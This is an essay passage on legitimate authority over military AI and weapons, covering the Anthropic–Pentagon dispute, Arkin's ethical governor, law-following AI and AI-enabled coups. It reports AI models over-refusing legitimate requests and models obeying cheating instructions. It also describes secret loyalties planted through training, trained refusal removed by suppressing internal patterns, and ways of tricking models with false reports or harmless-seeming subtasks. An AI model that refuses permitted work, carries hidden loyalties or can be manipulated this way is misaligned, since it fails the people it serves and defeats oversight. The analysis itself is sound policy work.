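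The opposite case arose in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". A reviewer who checked only the legal basis would have blocked it, while one allowed to set the law aside for a good enough cause could have approved it. But the second reviewer could also approve the next war that some government sincerely believed to be just. A check that runs before a machine acts is safer if it requires the order to be lawful and then also examines its aim. This rule would have blocked the Kosovo campaign, which the campaign's supporters will see as a serious drawback.

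People may also disagree about who the government is. After the election of November 2010 in Ivory Coast, two men were each sworn in as president. The electoral commission and the UN recognised Alassane Ouattara as the winner, but the country's Constitutional Council declared Laurent Gbagbo the winner, and he kept control of much of the army. The usual account of authority, which Phillips adopts, favoured Ouattara because it depends on representation and recognition. A weapon that checked only codes would have obeyed whoever held them at the defence ministry. Requiring a court's approval as well might not have helped, since the Constitutional Council had sided with Gbagbo.

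A purpose can also change after approval. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September and anyone who harboured them, with only one vote against. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on the same authorisation to fight Islamic State, arguing that the group had grown out of al-Qaeda, although the two had since split. Congress had not considered a war against Islamic State when it voted in 2001.

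An order can lose its purpose within a day. If the armed group empties the depot on Thursday night, Friday's strike will destroy no rockets but will still close the road. A condition in the order, such as attacking only while the drone detects rockets at the site, could prevent this. Aquinas applied a similar rule to fighting on holy days, which he thought was lawful when necessary but became unlawful "as soon as the need ceases". But if the rockets stay and only the minister's reason for the strike changes, the drone will not detect the change, so someone would have to question the minister again before dawn.

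## May a supplier, or the machine itself, refuse an order it judges illegitimate?

If nobody questions the minister again before Friday's strike, only those who carry it out can still stop it. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders, but a drone has no such duty, and the company that made its software may not know how it is being used. Some people would therefore let the supplier refuse, and others would design the machine to refuse.

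### The soldier's duty

On 29 October 1956, at the start of the Suez war, Israeli border police imposed a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border, with orders to shoot anyone found outside. Many villagers were at work and had not heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, the police shot people as they came home, killing nearly 50. Officers in neighbouring villages had received the same order but let the workers through. The military court that convicted several of the police held that a soldier must refuse an order whose illegality flies above it "like a black flag".

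International criminal law has a similar rule. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Even Bassok, who thinks an order should normally replace a soldier's own reasons, accepts this exception.

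The duty to refuse mostly covers atrocities and does little about orders that look ordinary but have an illegitimate purpose. A pilot sent to bomb the minister's depot would see a store of rockets, which is a lawful target, and would have no duty to refuse. The sailors off the invaded island would have no such duty either, because international law limits the crime of aggression to people who direct a state's policy.

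Refusal also works better when an order needs many people to carry it out. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag lawmakers out, which he denied. The troops did not, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave some credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

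Suppose, with invented figures, that each person needed to carry out an illegitimate order has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6 per cent if the order needs 100 people and 77 per cent if it needs five. Real soldiers influence one another, and one refusal may not stop an operation, but a leader who needs fewer people still faces fewer possible refusals. Replacing the other 95 people with copies of one model would not restore the safeguard, because copies given the same order will probably all obey or all refuse.

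### What Anthropic would not allow

A supplier can refuse much earlier, when it decides what to sell and on what terms. The most important recent case is the dispute between Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail.

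American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the defence department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

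That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

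On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no other supplier had raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, but agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

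The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

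### How much of a veto was it?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

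Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce that policy. It could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it. Its restrictions were contractual promises that the department could have broken without the company finding out.

The phone call would have been a bad arrangement, if Michael described it correctly. Both sides had reason to prefer a fixed rule. Officers can plan around a prohibition in a contract, but an exception granted by phone involves a company executive in an individual military decision, with little time and probably without the intelligence needed to judge it.

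### Two courts on the government's purpose

Anthropic sued twice, because the department had acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. The day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a contract that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

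The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

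On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the majority answered the free speech claim by concluding that the department acted because Anthropic refused to sign, not because of its opinions. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had kept working with it until negotiations over the clause failed. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

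Both courts had the same social media posts and timeline but disagreed about why the government had acted. They also had sworn statements, internal emails and months to decide, none of which a drone would have when checking the purpose of an order.

The government was divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November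 that the full court would probably agree. Anthropic entered December with one designation struck down and the other still in force.

### The government's case and the supplier's

Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, the limits on American forces would depend on which company had won which contract. An officer might also learn mid-operation that a tool was unavailable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he rejects the idea that it may supply an essential system and keep control over the system's lawful uses.

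A supplier that refuses to make a weapon does not thereby control the army. Anthropic says it never disputed the government's right to use another supplier. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Its lawyer told the judges in May that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

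A maker also knows things about its product that the buyer may not. An engine manufacturer that forbids use above a certain temperature is setting a technical limit, not dictating strategy. Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare was largely a limit of this kind, since Amodei based it on what Claude could do reliably. Such a limit should change when tests show that the machine has improved, and the government is entitled to see the evidence.

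Amodei defended the prohibition on mass surveillance on different grounds, arguing mainly that surveillance could be lawful and still be wrong because the law was out of date. That is a political judgement, in which a company has no special expertise. But the phrase "all lawful uses" does not settle the question either, because in practice the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. The minister's strike on the depot would count as lawful until somebody proved why he had ordered it.

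A supplier seems entitled to withhold its own work, but not to decide what the state may do. It should therefore refuse before the sale, in public and in terms that officers can plan around. The government may then buy from another supplier. Using a law against sabotage to ruin a company that refuses openly is much harder to justify, because other suppliers will learn to hide their doubts. A supplier's refusal protects the public only weakly, though, since it fails as soon as one competent rival accepts the job.

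### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2007 that the weapon itself should be able to withhold fire. His "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, is a piece of software between the part of a robot that plans an attack and the part that fires. It works in three steps:

1. It compares the planned attack with a list of prohibitions that engineers have drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any applies, the robot may not fire.
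2. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require it to attack this target. If they do not, it may not fire.
3. If both tests allow the attack, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would keep the harm within limits.

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. They based one scenario on a 2006 case in which an American drone filmed Taliban fighters gathered at a cemetery in Afghanistan and US forces did not fire. The simulated drone also held fire, because its rules put cemeteries off limits. Arkin's design let a human operator override the governor and recorded who took responsibility for the override.

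The simulation showed that software can apply a given rule to given facts, but it could not show that a real drone would recognise a cemetery. The governor also checks only the target and the method of attack. It would have approved the depot strike and every missile that the captain shot down off the island, because its rules did not cover the reason for the mission.

### Machines that obey the law before their owner

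In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a broader duty. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to take illegal actions, even on their owners' orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally break the law for whoever controls them. A human henchman may hesitate for fear of prison, but nobody can imprison software. Suing or prosecuting the person who gave the order may come too late, especially if that person runs the government.

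The law could support a machine's refusal by giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. A court could then decide whether an agent had broken the law, as it does with a person, and hold the people or companies behind it responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that do government work, where officials' willingness to refuse has long been a check on their superiors. A state could require proof that an agent follows the law before using it to arrest people or run a prison.

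This goes well beyond the soldier's duty, since it covers ordinary illegality as well as atrocities. It would have applied in Seoul, where the constitution lets the assembly end martial law and an order to drag its members out would plainly have been illegal. It would not have applied to the depot strike, because the minister's motive was what made that strike illegal. Many other cases are unclear even to lawyers, and a government that controls its parliament can make its next abuse legal before ordering it.

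### The warning about coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why refusal may matter more as machines replace people. Anyone seizing power has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace people with systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone with access to training could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it passed every test but served that person during a coup. Or a small group could keep exclusive use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

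They recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against helping with coups and train systems to follow them. They also recommend that auditors check these systems for secret loyalties, that several groups have access to the most capable ones, and that armed forces avoid depending on a single developer. Buying from several companies makes it less likely that every machine will share a hidden flaw, and partly restores the independence that soldiers in different platoons had at Kafr Qasim.

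Systems openly loyal to a head of state are the hardest case for any rule about refusal. If that leader can order engineers to retrain the army's machines, the machines will refuse only the orders the leader lets them refuse. For the rule to work, someone outside that chain of command would have to control changes to the software, or at least learn about them.

### What two companies tell their models

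AI companies already publish rules on whom their models should obey. The table compares the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who may give instructions | Anthropic, then businesses that deploy the model, then users, though the order is not strict | OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers, then those from users |
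| Claims of authority | The model should doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic | Text in documents, web pages and tool results has no authority by default |
| Illegal acts | The rule of law is one of many values to weigh | The model must not take illegal actions |
| Bids for power | The model should judge whether a bid is legitimate, and must never help with the most flagrant ones | No general test of legitimacy, but OpenAI rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance |
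| How to refuse | Openly, without sabotage or deception | By declining, without acting as an enforcer of law or morality |

Anthropic's document asks Claude to consider whether a bid for power uses a fair process, such as an election, rather than fraud or a coup; whether courts, voters and the press can still check the power afterwards; and whether the bid is made openly, because secrecy is often a sign of wrongdoing. It tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks. If someone has stolen Claude, it should stop helping and otherwise stay passive.

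OpenAI's approach is closer to checking who gave an order and whether it is legal. It is easier to predict and test, because a reviewer can see which instruction had the higher rank. Anthropic's approach might catch a lawful order with an illegitimate aim, but it relies on a model's judgement about politics, often based on a few pages of text that somebody else chose.

Neither document shows how a military system would behave. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version of Claude that the Defense Department used had a monitor that recorded risk scores but could not intervene. A government that wants its citizens to rely on a machine's refusal would have to publish the rules for the machines it uses.

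### Do models refuse?

Researchers have mostly tested refusal with much smaller wrongs than a coup. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a game in which people earned more by misreporting the roll of a die. They gave human agents and language models written instructions for reporting the rolls on someone else's behalf. When the instructions called for full cheating, about 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with about 93 per cent for GPT-4. An explicit ban on cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders to be ethical did.

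Those models are now old, and lying about a die roll is very different from firing on a parliament. But the result is still evidence against assuming that a machine will hesitate where people do.

Models can also refuse far too often. EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military, had veterans of the US Army and special forces write questions that a soldier might legitimately ask. It reported in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) that the worst of 31 public models and three military ones refused about 98 per cent of the questions. The company then suppressed the internal patterns linked to refusing in one military model. The share of questions the model answered rose by more than 66 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by only about 2 per cent. The company has a commercial interest in models that answer, but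 its result is a problem for anyone relying on trained refusal, because whoever holds a copy of the model can remove it with little loss of performance on other tasks.

### Errors, lies, vetoes and command

Even in civilian work, a machine can refuse legitimate requests by mistake. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about weapons. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit under fire could not wait for such a fix.

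A model can also be tricked into refusing a legitimate order or obeying an illegitimate one. An enemy could send a ship's computer false reports that its admiral had joined a coup, to make it stop defending the fleet. A leader planning a coup could describe the parliament as a building full of terrorists. The leader could also divide the work so that one system maps the building, another schedules the trucks and a third cuts the telephones, and give each a harmless explanation. Soldiers can be fooled in these ways too, but they can look out of the truck and recognise the parliament. A machine needs some source of information that the person giving the order does not control.

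Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto applies more strongly to refusal built into a weapon than it did to Anthropic's contract, because training can stop a machine from acting, while a contract is only a promise that somebody will not use it. A company that trained 10,000 drones to refuse certain orders would hold a power that no voter gave it. To prevent this, a legislature should decide what military machines must refuse, and the armed forces should test the machines before buying them. The department already had each new Claude model tested before approving it for operations, and a deployed model does not change by itself, so officers could learn its limits before they relied on it.

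Armies accept the risk that soldiers who refuse orders could lose them a war, because the duty to refuse covers so little. The same fear arises about machines, but their duty could be just as narrow. A machine would refuse only orders that no honest reading of the facts could make lawful, such as orders to shoot prisoners or fire on a sitting legislature. Commanders could still attack lawful targets, and the duty would not provide the kind of mercy that Shany and Shereshevsky value. A machine that refused would stop and report to a person outside the chain that gave the order, and would take no action against the commander.
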